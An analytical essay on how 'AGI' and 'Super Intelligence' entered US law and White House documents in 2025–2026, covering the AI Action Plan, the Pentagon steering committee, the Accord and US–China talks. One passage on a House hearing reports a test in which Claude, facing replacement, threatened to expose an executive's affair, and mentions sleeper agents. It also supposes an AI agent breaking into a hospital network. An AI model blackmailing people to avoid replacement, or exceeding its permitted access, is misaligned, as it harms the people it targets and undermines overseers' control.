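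The post fits the plan's idea of winning, because a contest between ecosystems makes more sense if no single model will dominate. But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because the drafters were not trying to keep expectations low. They promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once".

The plan describes itself as a set of policy goals "for near-term execution". Ball told Statecraft that most government strategies stop after announcing that AI will bring benefits and risks. He wanted each objective to come with two to six things agencies could do immediately with their existing legal powers and budgets. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter, he also wrote of finding what could be done "in the near term" for America's long-term interests.

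A subject could therefore drop out because nobody had a finished proposal for it. Ball had wanted a section on farming, but it was dropped because he didn't have enough recommendations that he firmly believed in. Something similar may have happened to AGI, because it is harder to think of an AGI task that an agency could finish with this year's budget.

This explains well why the plan has no AGI programme, but less well why it doesn't use the word. Defining AGI is a near-term task, and the Senate's 2024 roadmap had asked committees to do it. The plan's introduction also isn't limited to things that agencies can do now. It mentions unread ancient scrolls, for example.

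**Avoidance of a charged term.** Ball's remarks in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, support this explanation. He said that a year earlier many people on the American right would have dismissed alignment and loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff", but he thought this was changing. He said conservatives who worry about politically biased AI soon ask how anyone can know what values a system holds or what it will do, which he regarded as fundamental questions.

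Ball evidently took loss of control seriously, yet the plan he drafted doesn't discuss it directly. He had good reason to choose widely acceptable words. He described the president's supporters as a diverse coalition with many views on AI, and advised policy writers to look for ideas that get "different people rowing in the same direction". "Interpretability" and "robustness" could appeal to a general, a businessman and a safety researcher, while "AGI" might have divided them. Ball also said that a White House staffer's job is to carry out the president's vision, so his own opinions only partly explain the text.

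The other officials' language is consistent with this. Kratsios told the Senate that the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness". In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had equated arguments for better safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race for dominance. An official who saw safety warnings that way would be reluctant to use the term most associated with them in a presidential strategy. But neither man was talking about the plan's wording.

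The wish for near-term actions probably explains most of what the plan recommends, but the political baggage of the term "AGI" better explains why the introduction doesn't mention it. Doubt about AGI may have made it easier for Sacks to approve the omission. The CNAS commentary suggests a less political reason, that AGI lacks a clear definition and is therefore a poor basis for policy. The Senate working group had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of a clear definition.

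### Why people read it as an AGI document anyway

Some commentators called the plan's omission of AGI conspicuous because they thought AGI was close enough to belong in any serious AI strategy. A writer at the conservative American Enterprise Institute approved of the focus on competitiveness but worried that it left the country exposed to machines that could "outthink their creators". A critic told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control.

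Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, argues that the plan amplifies "the biggest risk of all", that AGI will emerge before its developers are ready to contain it. His claim is about the plan's effects, so it can hold even if the plan never mentions AGI. If companies build faster, with fewer rules and more electricity, and if their current approach eventually leads to AGI, then the plan brings AGI closer. Much depends on the second condition, which can't be settled from the plan's text.

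Other readers thought the proposals themselves were relevant to AGI. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, called the plan broadly accelerationist and framed around beating China, but praised its investments in evaluation, risk assessment and interpretability. He also observed that the presidential term, which ends in January 2029, matches many forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Zvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, judged the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". People who expect AGI want a government that can test frontier models and keep spies out of data centres, and the plan offers some of that.

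These readers are right that parts of the plan would be useful if AGI came. But it isn't an AGI document, because all its recommendations would still make sense if AGI never came. Pathogen screening, chip controls and research on unpredictable models are all worth considering for the AI that existed in 2025. The Commission's 2024 proposal, a programme to acquire AGI, has no purpose if AGI is impossible. People who cite the plan as evidence that Washington had officially joined a race to AGI are attributing the Commission's goal to the White House.

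## How did AGI and "Super Intelligence" enter law and White House documents in 2025 and 2026?

Congress wrote AGI into law less than five months after the White House left it out of the AI Action Plan. The first step was a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) dates the bill to 31 July 2025, eight days after the plan. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, the members would have been senior defence officials, and the secretary of defense would have had until 1 April 2026 to set the committee up.

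Lawmakers then put a very similar committee into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. House and Senate negotiators included it in the compromise text they released on 7 December, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the next day. The act became law on 18 December. By then the committee had a vaguer name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", and AGI appeared in its list of duties instead of its title.

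### The Pentagon's committee on AI futures

The first duty is to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces, sets six duties in all:

| Duty | Names AGI? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
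| Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems beyond today's, and for reducing their risks | Yes | Adoption and risk |
| Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips modelled on the brain | Yes | Forecasting |
| Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI | Yes | Adversaries |
| Study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders | No | Adoption |
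| Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails and attention to human override | No | Risk and human control |
| Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences | Yes | Adversaries |

The drafters named AGI in both duties about adversaries, but used a looser term, "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", in the duty most concerned with human control of their own systems. That term would cover AGI if anyone built it, so the committee still can't ignore AGI when it writes the guardrails.

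The provisions on human control are weak. The guardrails must preserve "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", so a commander could argue that a fast-moving battle makes it impractical. The committee must also assess how people's ability to override AI would affect commanders, but Congress did not require every system to have an override. Even so, the provisions go further than the US-China Commission's 2024 proposal, which included nothing on controlling an American AGI.

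Congress was also more careful than the Commission about China. The section names no country, and the word "any" in "any pursuit or development" leaves open whether an adversary is pursuing AGI. The committee's job is to forecast, plan and prepare, which includes finding out whether one is. Congress did not tell the Pentagon to build AGI or to get there first.

The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes the omission and gives a common understanding of AGI as AI that could automate most of the jobs that require human thinking today. That standard is economic and much lower than the Commission's. In May 2024, the bipartisan Senate working group had asked committees to define the term. Congress legislated 19 months later without doing so, which leaves Pentagon officials to decide what would count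 as "achieving" AGI.

This statute is the best single piece of evidence that rivalry brought AGI into official language. It names AGI, gives rivalry as a reason, and carries more weight than other kinds of official text. The evidence is still mixed, because the statute also gives danger and military usefulness as reasons, and because the committee has little power. The committee can't regulate companies, and its authority ends on 31 December 2027. But its conclusions could affect budgets and orders, because the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it.

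The members must meet at least every three months, but the act does not require the Pentagon to announce the meetings. It requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the committee first among the act's notable AI provisions, which also include a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

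### Genesis and the June memorandum

The White House adopted the Commission's Manhattan Project analogy but not its goal. The November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*. The Energy Department, which runs the mission, and its national laboratories trace their origins to the wartime project.

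The Genesis Mission, however, aims to speed up science. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data, so that AI can help run experiments and learn from the results. The mission could succeed with systems far short of AGI, whereas the Commission wanted AI companies to produce a new kind of machine. Banyan Hill, a newsletter for investors, claims that the order would push the country "toward the frontier of superintelligence", but nothing in the passages it quotes from the order supports this.

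Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that it replaced Biden's security memorandum of October 2024, and lists its four "pillars" as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption includes wider access to "advanced frontier models", which is much the same language as in Biden's memorandum. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz place the memorandum within a wider agenda that includes keeping technological dominance over China.

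The memorandum covers safety under "assurance", which requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also sets rules on who controls the AI. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system the agencies depend on. They must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy.

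The reason is that an army can't rely on a weapon that its supplier can switch off in the middle of a war. But the clause puts the company in the same category as an enemy, and the company may be the first to notice that a model is behaving dangerously. If the company can no longer disable the model, the government has to be able to do so, and to recognise when it should. Here "controllable" therefore means obedient to the government, which includes some, but not all, of what safety researchers want.

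The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq, the revision might radically change the American approach to such weapons.

### How "artificial" became "super"

Trump called for the name "Super Intelligence" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, two days before his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington. He objected to how the old name sounded, telling reporters on 26 September, "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. According to Business Today, he compared artificial intelligence to fake news when speaking to another group and said the technology was far bigger than the internet.

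"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial fur, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. The scientists who named the field meant the second. Trump's complaint is reasonable as a point about marketing, since many people do hear the first meaning, but it contains no claim about how capable the machines are or about China.

Hindustan Times suggests a more political motive: the White House wanted to improve AI's reputation. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The newspaper is inferring this motive, though it fits Trump's own talk of a "better name". Neither explanation involves the rivalry with China that the Commission had in mind.

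The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the fact sheet on Xi's visit, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". The full wording, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), does not explain which technologies are applicable.

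Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It later said that it valued Washington's use of the term but did not commit to adopting it, and its own statement called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xi was still saying "artificial intelligence" in November, according to Chinese state media.

### What the new name covers

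Trump made the change official on 29 September with Executive Order 14434. The order's purpose section describes "today's frontier systems" as doing much more than automating separate parts of human intelligence, and presents them as the start of "a new era of Super Intelligence". But its definitions section applies the new term more broadly, to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

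Under the definition, "SI" means AI, so an official who uses the term is not claiming that machines exceed human ability. "The agency will use SI to sort its mail" differs only in tone from "The agency will use AI to sort its mail". Replacing "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense with "AI" can change the meaning. "Nobody has yet built superintelligence" is a sensible statement, but the replacement would turn it into the false claim "Nobody has yet built AI".

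The change reverses the usual ranking, in which superintelligence is more advanced than AGI. In federal usage, "Super Intelligence" is now the broad category, and AGI would be one kind of it. This could get confusing in January 2027, when the Pentagon's committee has to report. The order covers reports but not statutes, so the committee keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its legal name while its members are supposed to write "SI". The order doesn't list "artificial general intelligence" among the terms to replace, so the report could discuss whether SI will ever reach AGI, which would seem backwards to readers outside government.

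The definition may change, because the president's assistant for science and technology has until 28 November to propose one that reflects the abilities described in the order's purpose section. A definition limited to frontier systems would exclude mail sorting, but it still wouldn't have to mean machines that surpass people, because that section mostly describes AI that amplifies "human ingenuity".

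Until Congress acts, the new term makes official documents harder to search. Before September 2026, a search of federal documents for "super intelligence" would probably have found warnings or boasts about machines more intelligent than people. After that, the same search could return a procurement notice for a chatbot. A presidential order created this ambiguity, whereas the Chinese term for AGI became ambiguous through ordinary usage.

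### The Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control over frontier models, which work as follows:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
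2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer includes a commitment that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a safety concern in the strict sense, because the harm comes from the model doing something nobody asked for. "Alignment" also has its technical meaning here, unlike in the AI Action Plan. None of the four commitments mentions China or the need to be first.

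The Accord therefore fails both halves of the test for texts about AGI and the race. It has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its commitments apply to frontier models, and its reason for them is danger rather than the race. Someone who read only the title could easily mistake it for a statement about machines beyond human ability.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator, and two evaluators could reach different verdicts on similar models. The companies agreed to meet and develop shared standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Under the current commitments, an auditor who finds a fault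 reports to the company's board, but nobody is required to tell the government or the public.

### The Dialogue and the incident channel

The fact sheet on Xi's visit also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which American and Chinese officials would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. The two governments agreed to set up a separate communication channel for "SI incidents". The reason is again danger, this time one that the two countries share. As before, nothing in the text depends on AGI.

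An incident channel is useful to rivals because each tends to suspect the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai during a test. Chinese officials can see that the intrusion came from the United States, but not whether it is an attack, a crime or an accident. If they assume the worst, they may retaliate. With a channel, an American official can tell them that the agent is acting outside its permitted limits and that the company is shutting it down. Chinese officials still have to decide whether to believe this, which is one reason to hold regular talks before anything goes wrong.

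The fact sheet does not define "incident", so the channel's scope is unclear. Under the American definition, an "SI incident" could be almost any computer failure involving AI. The two sides might instead limit the channel to cyberattacks, loss of control or military accidents. It is also unclear whether a government would have to report a problem inside one of its own laboratories, which it would be most tempted to keep secret.

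Trump expected the cooperation to be narrow. The day after the fact sheet came out, he refused to put "brakes" on American AI and said that the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. This dominance framing is consistent with an incident channel, because a government can warn a rival about an accident without sharing the technology behind it. It is harder to reconcile with a deeper exchange about risks, because explaining how a model went wrong can reveal how it works.

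### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the role of the federal government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon's committee must deliver its own report on AGI.

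Clayton explained the purpose to The Wall Street Journal. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that coming second increases known and unknown risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that "Being first will better enable us to address those risks".

In his remark, Clayton treats speed as a way to reduce danger. The argument is strongest for security, because a country with the best AI can probably find the holes in its own networks before a rival exploits them. It is weaker for safety, because being first doesn't by itself make a system controllable. The leading country has to use some of its lead to learn how to control the system, and Clayton did not say how much of the American lead he would be willing to use for that.

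It is also unclear what the United States would be first at. The Commission named AGI as the goal, but "Super Intelligence" officially means AI in general, which everyone already has, so no country can be the first to reach it. Clayton may have meant having the best models, or he may privately have meant AGI. Trump's "continues to lead" suggests the first reading. On that reading, the Force has the language of a race and the goal of dominance, like the Action Plan, and despite its name does not count as an official text about AGI.

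The Force's reported tasks deal more with danger than its announcement suggests. The White House has released few details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers biosecurity and threats to finance, energy, transport, farming and the water supply. The Force's members are to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would go well beyond the Accord. They are also to consider the harm that excessive regulation might do.

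Officials quoted in the press expect companies to remain the main managers of risk. Clayton said he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue", and pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both can punish companies that break their rules, a power the Force lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by authority from Congress, and her fellow Democrat Representative Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would produce concrete protections.

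NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* links the Force to Trump's competition with Beijing and reports that he did not intend to cooperate with Xi on governing AI internationally. Nine days earlier, his White House had announced the Dialogue, a forum for discussing risks with China. The Force is meant to keep the US ahead of China, yet both names include "Super Intelligence". The term covers all of AI, so its appearance in a document is no evidence of rivalry or of concern about danger. A reader has to look at what the document directs people to do.

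### What Shenzhen produced

The White House had promised the next exchange on "SI" by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the presidents' next meeting. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, for about an hour, and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account of what they agreed about AI. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes him, explains that "Superintelligence" was the Trump administration's word for AI. Without that explanation, Bessent would seem to be describing machines that surpass people and already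 make military decisions.

In November 2024, three days before the Commission published its call for a race to AGI, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version, if the two governments hold to it, is broader because it covers all major military actions. But it comes from a television interview, and "involved" is a weak word that would include an officer who approves a target in two seconds because a computer recommends it.

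The Chinese account was more general. Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, without limiting this to military uses. In Rediff's report of the Chinese statement, he asked for work against "security risks", while Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has "safety risks", probably because the Chinese word 安全 can mean either. This ambiguity matters for the Dialogue because one side could prepare to discuss hackers while the other prepares to discuss machines that people can't control.

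A new American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day, as the presidents met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued rules on remote access to such chips, the route that the Commission described in its 2026 report, and two Chinese ministries had objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that did not resolve the dispute over chips.

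Bessent's statement will be easiest to check against the Pentagon's rules. The understanding in Shenzhen will have some substance on the American side if the updated Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve major uses of force and gives that person enough time and information to refuse. It will have very little if the directive lets commanders hand those decisions to software.

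## Why does rivalry get AGI into official texts?

An official who warns about superintelligent machines needs colleagues to believe that such machines are possible and that they would be dangerous. Both ideas are unfamiliar, and Dean Ball recalled that many American conservatives used to dismiss such warnings. An official who wants money to build the machines before China does also needs colleagues to believe they are possible, but can cite the danger from China, which most of Washington already fears.

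Proposing a race is also less risky for an official's career than proposing limits, whatever its effect on the risk from AI. If AGI never arrives, the chips, power stations and data centres that Congress paid for are still useful. But if Congress had limited how large a model companies may train, the companies would have lost business for nothing, and the official who proposed the limit would look foolish.

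This advantage reaches official texts through institutions that watch China, agreement between the parties, company lobbying, and people worried about AI who find that talking about China gets them a hearing.

### Institutions that watch China

Most government bodies have few occasions to mention AGI. But the US-China Commission must send Congress recommendations every year, so one member, Michael Kuiken, could get AGI to the top of that official list by persuading eleven colleagues.

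The House of Representatives has a Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, which held a hearing on AI in June 2025. The notice published a week earlier, House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), said members would examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes like the CCP". The committee had therefore framed AI as a race before it heard from any witnesses.

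Defence committees write the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Most other bills die without a vote. The proposal for the Pentagon's AGI steering committee started out as a separate bill and became law as part of a defence authorisation act.

But an official body that can write about AGI won't necessarily do so. NSCAI was also preoccupied with China, but it treated general AI as a research topic. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission kept the same mandate after 2024, yet its published priorities no longer included an AGI programme, so the people in it and the mood at the time must have mattered too.

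### A rival both parties accept

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said "This isn't about left or right" as he opened the June hearing, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting a machine army. He said the machines were a form of AGI, which he defined as "AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". Almost immediately afterwards, he said, "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI".

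A congressman showed *The Matrix* as a warning about technology policy, which might have drawn jokes in another setting. Here he used it to introduce a claim about China that his colleagues were ready to accept. He cited no evidence for the claim, which was much stronger than the Chinese record supports.

Ritchie Torres, another Democrat, said the country should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower. Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", as Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports.

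Rivalry appeals to members partly because they can attach their own causes to it. Torres used it to defend tax credits for clean energy, noting that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States little more than 50. Krishnamoorthi used it to argue against deporting foreign researchers and cutting science grants. Darin LaHood, a Republican, asked whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would hold the country back. A year later André Carson, a Democrat, reminded the committee of the hearing and argued that an American lead would let voters choose protections for workers and civil rights.

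Politicians who see China as a rival do not always bring up AGI, though. Moolenaar spoke of a new Cold War and a new space race but did not mention AGI in his opening statement. Fear of China does not guarantee votes either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that supporters of the moratorium on state laws warned that America would lose the AI arms race without it, but Congress did not enact it.

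### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. The plan was to set out the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to the consultation's official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*. The White House (2025) later published more than 10,000 responses. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported at the time that the administration had already made clear that beating China was a major priority, so the companies that responded knew what officials wanted to hear.

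Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, tied AGI to China on the first page, saying that the American industry "approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI)" while facing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic (2025) preferred the term "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work independently for days or weeks. By most definitions, that would be AGI or something beyond it. Anthropic told officials that such AI "will be built during this Administration", possibly by late 2026 or 2027. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) was more restrained. Its summary does not mention AGI but says, "We are in a global AI competition, and policy decisions will determine the outcome."

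| Company | Term for the most advanced AI | Main requests | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Relief from state AI laws; a right to train on copyrighted work; faster construction of power and data centres; federal contracts | Less legal risk, cheaper expansion, a large customer |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Tighter controls on chip exports; government testing of models; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027; wider federal use of AI | Weaker Chinese competitors, more electricity, a large customer |
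| Google | "Frontier" models | Lighter export controls; relief from state laws; access to training data; more power; federal buying from several suppliers | Foreign cloud sales, less legal risk, a bigger share of federal business |

OpenAI's passage on copyright shows how rivalry can turn a commercial dispute into a matter of national security. Newspapers and authors were suing the company for training its models on their work without permission. It claimed fair use, which in American law allows some copying without the owner's consent. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use the same material whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI thus presented a ruling for the writers as a victory for Beijing, rather than as a court's judgement between the interests of writers and software companies.

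The company made a similar argument about state laws. It counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and said they benefited China, because states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also wanted gas turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centres to have priority under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating that the Commission had proposed for AI four months earlier.

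Anthropic and Google both invoked American leadership, then asked for opposite things. Anthropic wanted to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market, and to tighten the rules for countries where smugglers might operate. Google, itself a cloud provider, complained that the existing rules placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, also found that the companies disagreed about how to thwart China. Their positions follow their business interests fairly closely, but Anthropic also said that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require companies like itself to test for them, which would cost it money.

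*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests that companies might like the term AGI because a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date is nearly impossible to check, so it can attract investment and political attention for years. The theory is about the people who promote AGI, and explains less about why an official would believe them.

The Action Plan is the best evidence that lobbying alone doesn't explain how AGI gets into official texts. Companies wrote directly to the office that drafted the plan, and some of their requests matched the result. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its filing. Yet the plan leaves out AGI, the term that OpenAI had linked most closely to China. OpenAI didn't always use the term either. In its filing, it defends the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI", but the web summary,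 OpenAI (2025), has "AI as it advances" in the same place. Companies probably helped to make rivalry the standard argument for their requests, but the consultation doesn't show that they got AGI into an official text.

### People who worry about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control machines more intelligent than people. In June 2024, after the company fired him, he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays that combined fear of such machines with fear of China.

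Amadori and colleagues quote the main steps of Aschenbrenner's argument. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Once AI could do AI research, he argued, progress might become so fast that a lead of a few months would be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. China would be a formidable competitor if its government mobilised. The United States and its allies therefore had to get far enough ahead that China knew it would lose, and only then offer it a deal. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in return for rules on safety and on the technology's spread. He also expected Washington to take charge of developing AGI by about 2027 or 2028, in a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

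The essays had readers close to power, including Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who publicly recommended them in September 2024. Two months later, the Commission made its own call for a Manhattan Project. The proposals are clearly similar, but Kuiken may not have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner. The Manhattan Project comparison was already common, and Kuiken told Axios the reason for the proposal was that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI anyway.

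Aschenbrenner apparently believed in both dangers, and doesn't seem to have used China as a tactic either. At the House hearing, people more clearly used a discussion of rivalry to raise loss of control, whatever they thought of the rivalry itself.

One witness was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He had earlier co-founded Gladstone AI, whose 2024 report warned the State Department about AGI. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The second was towards superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result whoever built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed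 close. He assured members that he was not proposing to send "the Facebook friend request", and endorsing the first race let him ask for talks without sounding soft on China.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that "winning the race is a necessary, but not sufficient, achievement". He described a test in which his company's model Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional firm, read emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, and said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He then used this safety concern to argue about rivalry with China, saying "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." His recommendations included federal testing for such behaviour and tighter chip controls,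 which his company also wanted for commercial reasons.

Safety organisations made similar choices in the consultation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described its subject as catastrophic risks "to public safety and national security" in its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The description is accurate, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens both. It is also the one most likely to appeal to an administration that had little interest in the word "safety".

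With this approach, listeners may accept the race and ignore the warning. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He concluded "We have got to win", and asked whether attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. The third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" reduce speed. He suspected that China was having no comparable discussion of the risks, but Chinese scientists and a standards committee had been having one.

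Other members spoke about both the race with China and safety. Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people, and that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI but thought America had to win first. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry about AI that blackmails people. After an answer that covered hidden "sleeper agents" in Chinese models, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". The hearing gave people who worry about AI an audience they might not otherwise have had, but they could not control how that audience used their warnings.

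### Would officials have taken up AGI without China?

A simpler explanation is that officials began to write about AGI because AI was improving, companies said AGI was near, and ignoring it started to look negligent. On this account, China appears in the same documents because it happened to be the main topic in Washington at the time.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The officials and advisers who discussed AGI before November 2024 mostly did so out of interest in the science or concern about the danger. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) opened its filing on the Action Plan by citing the "breakneck pace" of progress in AI, and the Sanders and Casar bills of 2026 treat superintelligence as a danger to prevent.

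The two explanations are hard to separate in recent American history because the same events often support both. The Independent points out that the House hearing came about five months after DeepSeek introduced its low-cost model. The model showed officials that China was catching up and that powerful AI was becoming cheaper. Either could have made them think harder about AGI.

A better test would be to look at governments that are not trying to win the race. If official texts mention AGI because AI is improving, these governments should also have begun to write about it as the models got better, but if rivalry is the cause, they should mostly have kept to "AI" or "general-purpose AI".

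Britain is an awkward case for both accounts. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. The strategy mentioned AGI because of the danger and came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so neither rivalry with China nor the recent leap in the technology was needed. Britain's well-established community of researchers who worried about AGI may explain the mention better than either.

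The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on the developers of the most powerful "general-purpose AI models", so European lawmakers could respond to better AI without making AGI a legal category. But the EU is a poor example of a government outside the race, because its 2025 AI Continent Action Plan, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, commits it to becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". China is also a poor comparison, because it is the other supposed racer. Still, its brief mention of AGI in the 2026 plan shows that competition alone doesn't produce much talk of AGI.

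The most useful evidence would come from countries with no prospect of leading in AI, such as Norway or Uruguay. A researcher could collect their official texts since 2020, note when and why each country first mentions AGI, and compare the dates with major advances in AI and changes in the US-China rivalry. This evidence would be imperfect, because officials in small countries read American documents and may copy their vocabulary.

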